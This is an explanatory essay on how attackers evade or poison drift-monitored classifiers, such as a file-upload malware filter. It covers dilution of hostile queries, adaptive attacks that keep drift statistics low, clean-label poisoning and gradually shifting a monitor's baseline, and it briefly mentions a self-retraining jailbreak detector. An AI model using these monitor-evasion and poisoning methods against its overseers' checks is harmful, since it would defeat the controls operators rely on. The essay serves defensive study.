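Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured the effect of dilution on a more specialised test. The test compares a batch of pictures with 100 clean reference pictures and looks for changes that adversarial alterations typically cause in an image classifier's internal features. They set its false alarm rate at 5%. When 10% of the pictures in a batch of 1,000 were adversarial, the test flagged 96% of batches. It flagged 40% of batches when 5% of the pictures were adversarial, 11% when 2% were, and 7% when 1%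 were, which is barely above the false alarm rate.

Their analysis also implies that halving the hostile share takes about four times as many pictures to keep the same chance of detection. Both the batch and the reference set have to grow, because enlarging the batch helps less and less while the reference set stays at 100. The 500 queries at the file service are a share of 0.05%, one twentieth of the lowest share they tested, so by this rule both samples would have to be 400 times as large to match the already poor detection at 1%.

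Some searches take many more than 500 queries. Those that Lowd and Meek simulated against spam filters took a median of at least 9,000. Sent in a single day, 9,000 queries would far exceed the 1,920 that a daily KS test needs, but spread over a month they would come to only 300 a day.

A better objection is that a KS test on all the scores is a poor monitor for this purpose. A small search can stand out if the operator instead counts the files that score close to the filter's threshold. If that count is normally 3,000 a day and files arrive independently, its standard deviation is about 55, so 500 queries in the same band in one day would raise it by about nine standard deviations. Real counts vary more, because weekends differ from weekdays, but the operator would still have a good chance of noticing.

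### Successful inputs can look ordinary

Margin density, which counts inputs near the decision boundary, works only while the attacker's inputs stay there. In 2018, Sethi and Kantardzic tested their own method against a simulated attacker who avoids that region.

The experiment used four datasets: artificial points, mouse movements by people and bots, ordinary and phishing web pages, and pictures of the digits 0 and 8. Each dataset was made into a stream of 20,000 inputs, half of them from a class treated as malicious. The simulated attacker probed the classifier during the first half of the stream, mixing a few probes in with old malicious inputs so that accuracy hardly fell. The attacker then used the responses to estimate which inputs the classifier would accept with high confidence, and built the attack from only those. Every malicious input in the second half was an attack.

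Margin density raised no alarm on any of the four datasets. Accuracy over the whole stream was about the same as for a classifier that nobody monitored or updated:

| Dataset | No monitoring | Margin density | Hidden second model | All labels known at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4–93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5–97.4% | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1–91.3% | 93.8% |
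| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8–92.9% | 95.6% |

Dilution can't explain these failures, because half of the inputs were malicious. The attacks simply fell outside the region that margin density counts.

The hidden second model in the table is Sethi and Kantardzic's remedy. They rank the features by how well each one separates the classes, and assign them alternately to two models. Users see the verdicts of one model, while the other is hidden and used only for comparison. An alarm goes off when the share of inputs on which the two models give different verdicts moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value. The operator obtains labels only after an alarm, for the next 500 inputs. This method detected the attack on all four datasets, with 2.5% to 5% of the stream labelled. The ranges in the table come from two ways of retraining after the alarm.

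A small example with two features shows why hiding a model helps. Suppose legitimate inputs look like (1, 1) and malicious ones like (0, 0). If the visible classifier uses both features, an attacker can learn from its verdicts that both matter, and will submit (1, 1), which is indistinguishable from a legitimate input. If the visible classifier uses only the first feature, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the attacker can't learn anything about the second feature, however many queries they make. They have no reason to change it and may well submit (1, 0), which the hidden model rejects.

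Sethi and Kantardzic designed the attack themselves to avoid uncertain inputs, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not that real attackers behave this way. Margin density also did slightly better in a longer test with five successive attacks, each aimed at the latest version of the classifier. It still raised no alarms on two datasets, but raised two on each of the others.

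The hidden model's success needs the same caution, because the simulated attacker didn't know that the model existed. Someone who imitated a legitimate input in every respect, including features that never seemed to affect the verdict, would get past both models. The visible model also has fewer features to use, and Sethi and Kantardzic accept that this may make it slightly easier to evade. If the operator redistributes the features between the models after each attack, which gave better accuracy in most of their tests, a patient attacker could eventually learn about all of them.

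Dilution also affects disagreement between models. If the two models normally disagreed about 1% of the file service's million daily uploads, the daily count of disagreements would have a standard deviation of about 100 through chance alone. A hundred copies of an evading file would then add one standard deviation, and the alarm requires three. Disagreements are still a good place to look for attacks once something else has raised suspicion. In a test by Sethi and Kantardzic on artificial data, 5% of inputs were malicious. A small random selection for labelling was only 4% malicious, but the share rose to 48% when they took up to half of the selection from inputs on which the models disagreed.

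### Attackers who allow for the monitor

As well as avoiding the boundary, an attacker can try to keep a particular drift statistic low. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested this on a neural network that classifies Windows programs by 2,381 features with over 95% accuracy. Their simulated attacker has complete knowledge of the network and alters the feature lists of malware so that the network classifies it as harmless. Some versions of the attack also penalise distance from the original malware.

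They measured drift by comparing the network's scores for the original malware with its scores for the altered malware. One of their measures was the KS statistic. Another was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bins and computes

PSI = sum over bins of (c − r) ln(c/r)

where r is the share of original scores in a bin and c the share of altered ones. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as negligible and one above 0.25 as a major change.

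At Acharya and Zhang's low-drift setting, the most effective penalty in the main comparison cut the KS statistic from 0.018 to 0.012 and the PSI from 0.0025 to 0.0008. The share of malware that passed barely changed, falling from 3.10% to 3.09%. But an attack that gets only 3% of malware through is very weak. They give no miss rate for unaltered malware, and a network with 95% accuracy might well have missed most of that 3% anyway. Low drift at this setting may only mean that the alterations did very little.

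Allowing larger alterations raised both numbers. Without a penalty, the share of malware that passed went from 3.1% to 72%, and the average PSI from 0.10 to 0.51. In every run where at least half of the malware passed, the average PSI was between 0.30 and 0.51. These averages may understate the change. If the share of malware below the blocking threshold rises from 3% to 72%, the PSI is about 3 with just two bins divided at the threshold, so the published averages must come from a calculation that gives lower values.

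Some evidence suggests that attackers can accept larger alterations to the malware in exchange for less measured drift. When the attack included a penalty on the difference between the two groups' feature distributions and allowed larger alterations, 95% of the malware passed at an average PSI of 0.33. More malware passed, with less measured drift, than in the unpenalised attack. That PSI would still count as a major change, so no attack in this experiment got most of the malware through unnoticed.

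This comparison makes the monitor look more effective than it would be in practice, though. Acharya and Zhang compare malware with malware, which an operator can't do with live traffic without already knowing which files are malware. At the file service, only one upload in a thousand is harmful. Even if every harmful file moved from the top of the score range to the bottom, the KS statistic for all uploads would change by at most 0.001, about half the change needed for a daily test to detect it, so the attacker can ignore the monitor.

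### Missed files count as harmless

Error monitors count mistakes, and an evasion is a mistake whatever it looks like, so they can easily detect evasions if they have the correct labels. In Sethi and Kantardzic's experiment, a monitor that received the correct label right after every verdict detected the attack on all four datasets. In the longer test, it raised four or five alarms for the five attacks.

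The file service can identify a harmful file it passed only if somebody reports it or an antivirus product flags it. Before the search, the filter correctly blocked the attacker's hundred daily copies. Afterwards it passes them, and without a report or flag, the service records them as harmless and the filter's verdict as correct. The recorded error rate therefore stays the same, while the number of known harmful uploads falls by a hundred a day, which looks like an improvement.

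The filter used to block about 1,900 files a day and now blocks about 1,800. If arrivals were independent, that drop would be about 2.3 standard deviations on any one day and about six over a week, so an operator who tracks the number of blocked files might notice it. But the number also falls when an attacker gives up or a holiday begins, and a careful attacker can hold it steady by continuing to upload copies that the filter blocks.

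Auditing also helps, because an operator who reliably examines 1,000 randomly chosen passed files each day will find one of the hundred copies after about ten days on average. Since the copies are identical, the operator can then find all the others in the stored uploads. An attacker can prevent this by making every copy slightly different, but each copy would then have to pass the filter separately.

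### Blind spots that need no attacker

When a drift detector raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that the data hasn't drifted, even if nobody is trying to fool it. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024), Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer construct data streams that drift without setting off common detectors. Despite the title, such streams don't require anyone to search for a classifier's mistakes, because the detector misses the drift as a result of how it compares data.

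Suppose the file service used to receive office software and games at all hours, but users now send the office software in the morning and the games in the afternoon, in the same total numbers. The distribution then changes twice a day. A test that compares one whole day with the next will miss this because each day's mixture is the same as before. Comparing each hour with the hour before would reveal the change.

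An attacker may also go undetected by accident, without any skill or knowledge of the monitor. If they upload variants at a steady rate throughout the reference and recent periods, they contribute equally to both samples, and the difference between the samples is zero.

### Batches full of adversarial pictures

However, two-sample tests, which operators use to detect drift, have also detected adversarial inputs in bulk. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues reported this in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), as did Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton in *Failing Loudly* (2019). Carlini and Wagner responded to the first paper and to other proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), using attacks designed to evade both the detector and the classifier.

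Zhou and colleagues have since made such tests much more sensitive. They argue that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the usual statistic, mainly detects a shift in the average position of a batch, whereas adversarial pictures differ more in two other respects. One is how widely the classifier's internal features spread. For a batch, they measure the spread as

V = average of k(z, z) − average of k(z, z′)

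where k measures similarity, as in MMD, z is the list of features for one picture, and z′ that for a different picture. The first term is usually 1, so V is large when the pictures in a batch are unlike one another. Their first statistic is the squared difference between V for the new batch and V for the reference set.

The test also compares how stable the features are in the two batches. It adds random noise to each picture 200 times and records how the features vary together. Many adversarial pictures lie close to a decision boundary, so their features should respond to noise less steadily than those of clean pictures. The second statistic compares these patterns of variation between the batches, and the full test combines both statistics. The threshold comes from random splits of the pooled pictures, as with MMD.

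When batches contained only ten pictures, all adversarial, the combined test detected practically every batch, while an MMD test detected 29%.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether their two statistics could distinguish an attack from harmless drift. For the drift, they used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of pictures in the same ten categories as the classifier's training data. The two statistics flagged 8% and 10% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, compared with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Both flagged 100% of the adversarial batches. When the researchers raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless batches caused an alarm, the statistics still flagged 99.6% and 99.9% of the adversarial ones.

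This near-perfect separation came from a test with very favourable conditions. Each adversarial batch contained 50 adversarial pictures and nothing else, the attacker did not try to evade the test, and the harmless drift was mild. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics are not specific to attacks, so a harmless change that altered the spread or stability of the features could also set off the alarm. The 99.6% and 99.9% figures are therefore evidence about only one attack and one kind of drift, and drift detectors could still miss other attacks.

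Adapting to the test helped the attacker, but how much depended on the attack. In one set of experiments, the attacker tried to keep the test statistic low while still fooling the classifier, and the share of ten-picture batches that the spread statistic detected fell from 100% to 19%. The combined test still detected 82% of ten-picture batches and nearly all batches of twenty or more. Against a different adaptive attack, modelled on Carlini and Wagner's, the combined test detected only 45% of batches of 50. That was still much better than a detector that judged each picture separately, which detected none of the pictures from the same attack.

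Diluted and adaptive attacks also call for different statistics. When only 20% of the pictures in a batch of 50 were adversarial, the spread statistic alone caught 78% of the batches, while the combined test caught 35%. But the spread statistic is also the easiest for an adaptive attacker to suppress. An operator who expects both kinds of attack would have to run both tests and accept more false alarms or stricter thresholds.

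### When larger alterations are more visible

An attacker who can make larger changes to a file is usually better at evading a plain classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that a drift detector can reverse this. In their study, a classifier labels each new file, and a drift detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data. A person then inspects the 500 most drifted files and blocks any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the file harmless and the file isn't among those 500.

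The simulated attacker looks for a single alteration that works on any piece of malware. The attacker knows a tenth of the training files and uses them to build substitute models. To keep the malware working, the attacker may only increase feature values, and for Windows programs only 17 of 2,381 features can change.

Yang and colleagues tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers so that files of the same class end up close together. It then measures a new file's distance from the centre of each of the two classes, relative to the typical distance in that class. It counts the file as drifted if it is unusually far from both centres. The most relevant version of Transcendent here uses the same lists but draws a flat boundary between the classes. It treats a file as typical of its predicted class if the file is at least as far from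 the boundary as most of that class's training files, and as untypical of the other class if the file is well outside that class's side of the boundary.

The difference matters most when an alteration moves a malware file well past the typical harmless file. If the compressed list were a single number, malware might be centred at −3, harmless files at 3 and the boundary at 0. An alteration that moves a malware file from −3 to 3 makes it look like an average harmless file to both detectors. A larger alteration might move it to 9, six units from the nearest centre, so CADE would rank it as highly drifted. But it would also be nine units from the boundary, further than almost any real harmless file, so Transcendent would rank it among the least drifted files.

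In the experiments, making an already large alteration larger could reduce the attacker's success against CADE, because the resulting feature values were unlike anything in the training data. Against Transcendent, large alterations designed only to cross the classifier's boundary could succeed more often than ones designed to reach the centre of the harmless files. Yang and colleagues say the attacker has to choose a substitute model that suits the detector. An operator can't count on the attacker choosing badly, but running both detectors would at least make the choice harder.

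Poisoning produced a similar result. The attacker made the same alteration to harmless files and got them into the training set with their correct labels. The retrained classifier could then learn to treat the alteration as a sign of a harmless file, and pass malware that carried it. Adding more poisoned files generally makes this attack more effective against a classifier alone, but could make it less effective against a classifier combined with CADE. CADE's compression has to keep enough detail to reconstruct each file, and there wasn't enough room near the centre of the harmless class to keep many poisoned files distinct. CADE therefore learned to place files with the alteration further out, where malware carrying it looked drifted. Yang and colleagues report similar effects for Transcendent.

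This protection was an accident of the detector's design. But in the same experiment, the operator retrained on the files that the drift detector ranked as most drifted, so a high drift score would put a poisoned file in the training set.

Inspecting 500 files was also generous, since that was about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of its Android files. At the file service, inspecting 8% would mean 80,000 files a day. If staff could inspect only a few hundred a day, an altered file would have to look far stranger to be selected.

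### When a drift detector catches an attack

A drift detector is likely to catch an attack if hostile inputs make up a large share of the sample and differ from ordinary inputs in the property that the detector measures. An attacker who knows this can send fewer hostile inputs, make them less unusual, or both, but each option slows the attack or reduces the number of successful evasions.

A drift detector is most likely to notice a search after it has ended, when many people upload the file that one person found. Suppose that 5,000 identical copies arrive in a day and make up 0.5% of that day's files. The copies all have the same score, which makes them easy for a KS test to detect. If at least half of the ordinary files score below the copies, the cumulative score distributions of the two groups differ by at least 0.5 just below the copies' score. Otherwise, they differ by at least 0.5 at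 that score. The copies therefore move the KS statistic by at least half of their share, or 0.0025, even if their score is average. This is above the daily threshold of 0.0019, but by then all of the copies have passed the filter. Varied copies whose scores were spread out like those of ordinary files would not move the statistic.

To catch the search itself, the operator needs samples in which the attacker's queries aren't outnumbered, most obviously by testing each account separately. An account used only for searching might send 50 hostile inputs in a row, like the batches that Zhou and colleagues tested. But they tested finished adversarial images, and many queries in a search are failed attempts that may look different.

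Testing each account separately also multiplies false alarms. With 100,000 active accounts, a test at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them each time it was run, even if every account's uploads were a random sample of the whole service's. Real accounts vary much more. One developer uploads only games and another only printer drivers, and a test against the service's overall traffic would correctly flag both as unusual. The operator can instead compare each account with its own history, but a new account has none, and an attacker can open a new account for each search.

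## When an attack is handled as drift

Suppose the file service learns from late antivirus labels that it has been passing a hundred copies a day of a harmful file. The operator adds the correctly labelled copies to the training data, retrains the filter, checks that it now blocks them, and closes the case. This would be reasonable if a new compiler had caused the misses. But if an attacker found the file by searching for one the filter would pass, they can search again after the retraining. The attacker may also have supplied some of the data for the update, and a monitor that continually updates its baseline may now classify the attack as normal traffic.

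### The attacker searches again

Say the attacker needs one day to find a file that passes, and the operator needs 30 days to get correct labels and retrain. The file works for 30 days, the attacker spends a day finding another, and the cycle repeats. If a search takes s days and its result works for w days, the attack succeeds for a share of the time equal to

w/(w + s)

which here is 30/31, or 97%. Retraining every night wouldn't help while labels take a month, because the training data would still lack the correct label for the latest file. If labels arrived within a day, nightly retraining would reduce the share to about half. Making the search harder also helps. If it took ten days instead of one, the share would be 75% with month-old labels and 9% with one-day labels.

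Updating a detector for drift doesn't necessarily make the next adversarial search harder. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift when labels are scarce. AdvDA turns each program into an image, which a neural network reduces to 512 numbers. During an update, a second network is trained to tell from these numbers whether a file is old or new. The first network is trained to prevent this while still separating malware from harmless files, so that what it learned from old files also applies to new ones.

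The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, Li and colleagues updated the detector with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's files. Drift was substantial, since 35% to 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before.

They then attacked each of the five updated detectors. A white-box attacker, who knew the whole network, made small changes to the pictures and succeeded every time in every month. The altered pictures did not have to correspond to working programs. A black-box attacker, who saw only the detector's score, had to alter the program itself without breaking it, and succeeded 13% of the time.

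The 13% is weak evidence that adapting to drift protects a detector. The same black-box attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, which reads a program's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think AdvDA's picture-based network is insensitive to small local changes, and that the adaptation may make it even less sensitive. They didn't attack the same network without the adaptation, so how much the adaptation helped is unknown.

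They also tried adversarial training, continuing each month's training on altered malware. The results are averages over the five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%:

| Added training | White-box attacks that succeed | Black-box attacks that succeed | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small changes to pictures | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
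| Changes to pictures four times as large | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Altered programs, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered programs, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

For the two detectors trained on altered pictures, the white-box attack in the table could make changes only as large as those in training. When the changes could be four times as large, the attack's success rate rose from 3.2% to 75.9%. Training on one kind of attack also gave little or no protection against the other. The detectors trained on altered programs failed against every white-box attack, and those trained on altered pictures did about as badly against the black-box attack as the original detector.

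A repair can last for a while. The detector trained on altered versions of new malware withstood about 95% of fresh black-box searches, detected almost as much unaltered malware as before, and needed only half an hour more per update. But each search could try only about 240 alterations per file, and the attacks used only malware that all nine detectors in the study recognised. That malware was probably the easiest to recognise, and less obvious malware might need fewer changes to evade detection.

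Retraining can also block a particular file without reducing the attacker's skill at making new ones. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who practises on a substitute detector of Android malware, learning which alterations to make and when to submit the result. The attacker then attacks the target detector, seeing only its verdicts. When the two detectors had the same design and features, the attacker evaded the target with 96.6% of the malware, using 3.6 queries on average and never more than 20. The success rate was the same when the detectors were trained on data from different years, so changing the year of the data did not make the attacker's experience less useful. Files that had evaded the substitute evaded the target only 59.4% of the time when submitted unchanged.

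In another test, McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month for three years, using 400 labelled apps that the detector was least certain about. These updates raised the average F1 score from 0.27 to 0.50, but a white-box attacker's success rate fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%. The updates also weakened adversarially trained detectors, which the attacker evaded 0.1% of the time without updates and 19.4% of the time with them. Adding freshly altered malware to each monthly update kept the evasion rate at 0.6% with almost no loss in F1.

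The attackers in that test never changed their tactics, so the 0.6% measures protection against a known attack. In a separate test, white-box attackers who trained against the hardened detectors evaded them 9.9% of the time.

### The attacker supplies the training data

Before the correct labels arrive, the file service records every copy it passes as harmless. In a month that makes 3,000 wrong labels among 30 million uploads, or one in ten thousand, but few other files may resemble the attacker's. If the operator retrains on these records, nearly all the examples of that kind of file will be labelled harmless. The new filter may then pass such files with even more confidence, along with other harmful files that share the same alteration.

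Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) divide such poisoning into two classes in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. An attacker can insert single false instances, such as ordinary inputs with wrong labels, or false concepts, which are groups of inputs that together look like a real new pattern. An outlier filter may remove some of the single instances, but a false concept is harder to remove because its inputs are consistent with one another.

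Poisoning can cause false adaptation, in which the classifier adjusts to a change that hasn't happened. It can also delay adaptation to a real change. If a new compiler is spreading, for example, an attacker might keep uploading files in the old style with misleading labels, so that the old boundary still seems right. Poisoning can also waste labelling effort, even when the service's staff label every file correctly. If they can examine 500 unusual files a month and an attacker supplies 400 of them, only 100 places remain for files that would reveal real drift.

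Korycki and Krawczyk tested these attacks on 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million inputs, half artificial and half from real applications. They used five standard drift detectors, which monitor a classifier's errors, to trigger adaptation. In one experiment, they gave wrong labels to a random 5% to 25% of the inputs. Accuracy was still acceptable at 5% and 10%, but often approached that of random guessing at higher levels.

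In the other experiment, Korycki and Krawczyk inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 inputs each. With enough false concepts, the classifier did worse than random guessing no matter which of the five detectors it used. 100 concepts contain only 25,000 inputs, at most about 2.5% of a stream. Mistakes on those inputs alone would lower accuracy by only a few percentage points, so most of the damage must have come from how the classifier adapted to them. Korycki and Krawczyk attribute the damage to the false data taking over the updating process.

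They also built a drift detector to resist poisoning. It trains a small neural network to reproduce recent inputs and their labels, giving less weight to inputs that look corrupted. It signals drift when the trend in the network's reproduction errors changes. With this detector, accuracy didn't drop sharply on any stream, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

That is encouraging, but the attacks weren't designed to fool the new detector. Random wrong labels are closer to ordinary noise than to a deliberate attack, a distinction Korycki and Krawczyk draw. Someone who could change a quarter of the labels could do more harm by choosing which ones. The size of the improvement is also hard to judge from their summary score, because under the printed formula a higher value means a greater loss of accuracy, but their discussion of the results treats it as better performance.

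A drift detector can select poisoned inputs for training. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that poisoned inputs and inputs reflecting real changes in the world both differ from the original training data, so a drift detector may treat them alike. A few poisoned inputs can also enter an update unnoticed among many legitimate new ones.

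Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested a clean-label attack, in which the operator correctly labels harmless files that carry a planted pattern, and the classifier learns to trust the pattern. An error monitor raises no alarm while the poisoned files arrive, because the classifier classifies them correctly.

### The reference moves

An operator who compares each day with recent days avoids repeated alarms about changes that are already familiar. But an attacker who moves slowly enough can then change what counts as normal. Suppose a monitor counts the files that score between 0.7 and 0.9, normally 3,000 a day, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a reference m by more than 150. At the end of each day, it updates the reference using that day's count x:

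m_new = m + a(x − m)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the reference follows the traffic. An attacker who keeps the count exactly 150 above the reference raises the reference by 150a every day. If the number of ordinary files stays at 3,000, then after t days the attacker can send

150 + 150at

files a day in that range without causing an alarm:

| Update speed (a) | Time to absorb half of a genuine jump | Hostile files a day after 30 days | Hostile files a day after 100 days |
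|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reference) | never | 150 | 150 |
| 0.1 | about a week | 600 | 1,650 |
| 0.5 | one day | 2,400 | 7,650 |

A faster update deals with genuine drift sooner but also lets the attacker expand faster. Real counts vary by chance, so the attacker would have to stay somewhat further below the limit, which would slow the attack but not stop it. With a = 0.1, a second monitor with its reference fixed at 3,000 would raise an alarm on the second day, when the attacker sends 165 files.

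Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009). They studied a detector that learned the normal traffic patterns of a large computer network and flagged departures from them. Attackers who added moderate amounts of extra traffic while the detector was learning had a much better chance of hiding a later attack. In one version, the attackers increased the extra traffic gradually over several weeks of retraining. The researchers reduced the effect with robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

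A classifier that retrains on its own predictions, like the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested, could have the same weakness. Each hostile input that it narrowly accepts becomes a training example labelled harmless, and may move the decision boundary far enough that the classifier accepts the next one.

### When retraining is still worthwhile

Retraining quickly may be the best option for an operator who can't identify the attacker, and it makes the attacker search more often. If each search takes 500 queries and one day, an attacker facing monthly repairs makes about 500 queries a month. If labelling and repair take one day instead, the attacker has to search every second day and makes about 7,500. The extra queries take time and leave a longer query record, which gives stateful detection more data. Fast repairs also stop people who merely copy a successful file.

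Adding newly altered malware to each update helps further, as both Li and colleagues and McFadden and colleagues found, but this kind of training also goes out of date. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors to resist only half the alterations in their collection. White-box attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. As the researchers gave the attackers the rest, a tenth of the full collection at a time, the success rate rose to 91.3%.

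Doubling the number of alterations is a severe test, and attackers who saw only verdicts would probably have done worse. But real attackers invent alterations that the defender hasn't thought of, so an operator who relies on adversarial training has to look for new attack methods as well as new malware.

Retraining is safest when the operator has verified the labels independently of the filter's verdicts. For the file service, this means keeping recently passed files out of the training data until antivirus products have had time to detect any malware in them, or having a person examine a sample. The two malware studies used only 400 or 500 labels a month, but malware was far more common in their data than at the file service. To find malware with so few labels, the staff would have to choose files that look suspicious, and an attacker can influence that choice.

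Correct labels don't prevent clean-label attacks either. Yudin and colleagues look for inputs that carry a planted pattern by adding increasing amounts of noise to each input and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. They expect the output to change most for poisoned inputs, because noise destroys the pattern that made the classifier accept them, and less for inputs that are merely new. Preliminary results on network traffic and Android apps supported the idea, but the noise must be strong enough to destroy the pattern without disturbing every input.

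The operator can also limit how much one source contributes. If no account may supply more than ten files to an update, an attacker with one account can get in only ten of the 3,000 copies, and would need 300 accounts to get them all in. That would be hard for one person, though the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported used thousands of accounts. The limit also has a drawback when nobody is attacking, because it makes a large software company's files rarer in the training data than among the uploads.

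Finally, the operator needs a reference that routine updates can't change. Besides a fixed traffic count, it can include a set of files with verified labels and every evasion discovered so far. The operator tests each retrained filter on this set before deploying it, and investigates if the new filter passes harmful files that the old one blocked. Such a test could have revealed how monthly updates weakened the hardened detectors in McFadden and colleagues' experiment.

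A frozen set can't reveal an attack that nobody has discovered, and it will become less representative as compilers and rules change. The operator can add newer files after a person has checked them, but should keep the old ones and report the results for each period separately. Otherwise, a growing number of easy new files could hide a filter's failure on an old attack.

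## When drift is handled as an attack

The opposite mistake can start with the same 200 missed files a day. This time a new compiler has caused the extra misses, but the operator believes someone is searching for files that pass. So the operator hardens the filter with adversarial training, lowers its threshold, and closes accounts that look suspicious.

Lowering the threshold will catch some of the missed files, but it will also block more harmless ones. Suppose that catching the 100 lost files a day raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The filter then blocks about 2,000 more harmless files a day, or twenty for every extra harmful file it catches. Retraining on labelled files from the new compiler might have caught the same harmful files without blocking so many harmless ones.

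### Hardened classifiers and ordinary change

The wrong diagnosis would matter less if adversarial training also protected a classifier against drift. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificially altered pictures, including adversarial ones, and others used unaltered pictures from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by repeating the original procedure.

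Classifiers that do better on the old test set usually do better on the new one too, so a high score on new pictures doesn't prove that a classifier copes well with change. Taori and colleagues allowed for this with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected from the score on old pictures

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ordinary classifiers. A second measure, relative robustness (τ), is the change in a classifier's accuracy on new pictures when a developer applies a protective method to it.

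Effective robustness can be positive when relative robustness is negative. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores 80% on old pictures and 68% on new ones, and hardening lowers these scores to 60% and 52%. If ordinary classifiers that score 60% on old pictures typically score 46% on new ones, the hardened classifier has an effective robustness of +6 points. But its relative robustness is −16 points, because it scores 52% on new pictures instead of 68%, so its users would have been better off without the hardening.

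Among the classifiers with special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks and 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise. Only training on much more data helped with several kinds of natural change, and it helped little. At best, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

In a test on video, adversarial training raised effective robustness by an average of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. The test scored each classifier on the worst of several nearly identical frames, which amounts to a small search for a mistake. But relative robustness was still negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common type of network. One adversarially trained classifier did better on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects,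 with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

### Later comparisons

Larger and newer studies mostly find that ordinary accuracy predicts performance under natural change better than adversarial robustness does. Across the more than 31,000 classifiers and 172 pairs of datasets in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), ordinary test error was generally the best predictor of accuracy on the shifted data. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), accuracy on unaltered images correlated most with accuracy under common perturbations and least with robustness to one type of adversarial attack.

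*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) studied 326 ImageNet classifiers and found that adversarial training improved robustness to pictures from other domains. This is consistent with the example above, because the paper measured robustness as accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. In the example, hardening would raise this ratio from 85% to 87% even though the classifier would get fewer pictures of both kinds right. The paper also found that adversarial training significantly lowered ordinary accuracy and made it less even across classes.

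Their unfamiliar pictures were also mostly sketches, silhouettes and other renditions, where texture changes a lot. Taori and colleagues had found a benefit for this kind of change. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that some protective methods helped with changes in texture and fine image detail but not in geographic location.

The benchmark *OODRobustBench* allows a comparison in the other direction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, mainly asked how well hardened classifiers resist attacks after the pictures change, but they also tested two leading methods for coping with corrupted pictures, PLAT and CARD-Deck. The scores below are for small pictures in ten categories, and the changed pictures include both natural and artificial shifts:

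| Training method | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, changed pictures | Accuracy under attack, original pictures | Accuracy under attack, changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The methods that were most accurate on changed pictures had almost no resistance to attack. The adversarially trained classifier resisted about half of the attacks but was about 16 points less accurate on changed pictures than PLAT, which used the same type of network.

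Drift also reduces the protection that hardening provides. When the pictures changed, the hardened classifiers' accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on small pictures and 27 points on ImageNet. An operator who hardens a filter but postpones retraining for fear of poisoned data may therefore also lose some protection against attackers.

Adversarial training has helped with natural change in at least one case. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, with different equipment and background noise. Adversarial training improved the average score on unaltered test recordings by up to 10.5%, a relative gain, like going from 0.40 to 0.44. This may be a favourable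 case, because a change of microphone alters the sound but not which bird is singing.

### Why so little protection carries over

Adversarial training prepares a classifier only for the small alterations its developer chose, but fog, a new camera angle or a new compiler can change an input far more. The training can also cause more errors if the correct label changes. For example, if a file service bans mining programs it used to allow, a filter trained to pass every slightly altered version of one such program will be wrong about all of them.

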